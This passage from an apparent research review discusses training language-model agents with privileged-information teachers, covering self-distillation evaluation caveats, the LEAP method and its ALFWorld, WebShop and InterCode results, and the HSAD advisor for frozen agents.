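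Engineers can also gradually reduce the teacher's influence during training, as TGRL did for a robot hand. *One Symptom, Three Levers* lists the timing of guidance as one of the main ways to control self-distillation. AOPSD increases the guidance instead, giving its teacher more of the solution as the student improves.

### Small tests and one family of models

Many of these gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the tests. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that one model's score on a 30-question competition can differ by up to 15 points between two sets of random samples. Wu and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues reduce this variation by averaging 12 samples per question. But both groups report mostly single training runs, so most of their results don't show how much the scores would change if they trained the model again.

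AOPSD, DOPD, DAPD, OASIS and Zhang's method were all used to train Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters. This matters because even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores. The review reports that this effect is absent in two other families, Llama and OLMo. It recommends repeating experiments outside the Qwen family and comparing each teacher with one given empty or random privileged information. Hossain and colleagues made this comparison when they analysed the teacher's predictions.

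Response length is another limitation. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation did most of its damage when models could write 32,000 tokens or more. Zhang allowed about 1,000 tokens and Du and colleagues about 12,000, so their tests could miss that damage. Wu and colleagues allowed almost 39,000, which makes DAPD's results better evidence for models that reason at length.

### LEAP: a teacher that keeps its secrets

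For an agent, the hidden information may be the location of an object or the product a customer wants. *Better than Your Teacher* trains such agents with LEAP, a form of DAgger in which the teacher is also a language model. When the student fails, the teacher reviews the attempt using the hidden information and rewrites the reasoning and action at the steps that need correcting.

The teacher is told to use the hidden information without revealing it. For example, one student was looking for a phone by opening drawers one at a time. The teacher knew the phone was on a particular desk, but it told the student that phones are often on desks and that searching those first would be quicker. The student can apply this advice in another house.

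A theorem in the paper describes the compromise. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the student's policies satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,\big(\epsilon + \gamma_N\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $H$ reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake, $\gamma_N$ is a training error that shrinks with more rounds, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the teacher's actions are from those of the best policy available to the student. Suppose $H = 1$ and $\gamma_N$ is negligible. A teacher that earns a reward of 0.9 per step with $\epsilon = 0.4$ guarantees the student 0.5 per step, while a weaker teacher that earns 0.8 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ guarantees 0.7.

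The researchers tested this trade-off in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks. They wrote five prompts, each encouraging the teacher to use more of the hidden information than the last, and trained a student with each for one round. Before training, the student succeeded 65.7% of the time. Afterward, it succeeded 73.1% of the time with the most cautious teacher, about 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the most open one. The most open teacher recommended the right actions but justified them with facts that the student couldn't know.

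The table below shows LEAP's results in three environments, with GPT-4o as the teacher. The last column shows how GPT-4o did without the hidden information.

| Environment | Hidden information | Student before | Student after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar games | Object locations and best actions | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, online shopping (score) | Product details and a suitable product | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
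| InterCode, command-line tasks | The correct command | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The student had 8 billion parameters in the first two environments and 70 billion in the third. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 41.4% to 49.9% on the command-line tasks but still scored well below GPT-4o.

In ALFWorld, the hidden information mattered more than the strength of the teacher. When the student's own model replaced GPT-4o as the teacher, the student still reached 91.8% success after two rounds. The training method also mattered. After one round, students trained directly on the corrections succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with at most 71.6% for those trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer the correction to its own action.

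LEAP controls the teacher only through its prompt, while π-Distill (2026) also trains the teacher. According to Koyluoglu, π-Distill trains a teacher with privileged information and a student without it in a single model, to learn from frontier agents in multi-turn tasks. A2D also trains its expert alongside the learner, but specifically to raise the learner's return.

### Advice for an agent that nobody can retrain

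Companies often use agents whose weights they can't change. Koyluoglu's method, HSAD, keeps the agent unchanged and trains a small advisor to add guidance to the agent's prompt. A strong model first studies the agent's failures and turns them into a fixed list of strategies and specific instructions. The agent then tries every strategy on every training task. A teacher that has the correct answers and all the results picks the advice that would have helped, and the advisor learns to predict this advice from the task alone. Because the teacher mostly chooses from fixed lists, it has little opportunity to leak an answer.

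The main test used a financial research agent from Samaya, the company where Koyluoglu works. On 220 public questions, the advisor raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's own high-effort setting reached 56.0% but cost $1.81 per question, compared with $1.14 with the advisor.

On a separate set of questions, the teacher's advice raised coverage of the essential criteria by 6.3 points, and the advisor's raised it by 6.2 even though the advisor didn't have the answers. The teacher's advice gave no benefit without the concrete instructions, which were general ones such as covering every company named in the question equally.

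The advisor did less well when the best advice depended on facts it lacked. In a test of writing database queries, rerunning each question with the strategy that had worked best in hindsight raised accuracy by 11.3 points. The advisor, which didn't receive the structure of the database, raised it by 3.1 points. Koyluoglu cites a study that similarly found that self-distillation works when the privileged information is a rule that applies to many inputs and fails when the information is specific to one.

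In WebShop, advice raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%, but most of this gain was possible without hindsight. Copying the required size and colour from the customer's request into explicit instructions raised the share to 19.4%.

### Searching and asking

ALFWorld is the clearest test of whether these methods teach an agent to look for missing information. The trained student searched more efficiently. For example, it looked for a watch on side tables and dressers, whereas its predecessor had checked shelves one by one. Across all the unfamiliar games, its average number of actions fell from 18.6 to 11.3.

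But in this kind of search, the teacher only needs to recommend what an informed expert would do. The teacher sends the student to a desk because the phone is there, and over many games the student learns where phones usually are. The button in Tiger Door is different, because an expert who knows the goal's location never needs it.

The command-line tasks come closer to that case. A teacher with the correct command doesn't need to list the files first, but a student may have to. The 70-billion-parameter student used slightly more actions after training (5.1, up from 4.8), so it had not simply learned to submit an answer immediately. The count doesn't show how many of those actions inspected files.

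The LEAP and HSAD experiments did not test whether an agent would ask a person for a missing detail. In WebShop, LEAP's teacher has an example of a suitable product, and the student has the customer's request. If the request left out the size, the teacher could recommend the right size, but the student would need to ask the customer.
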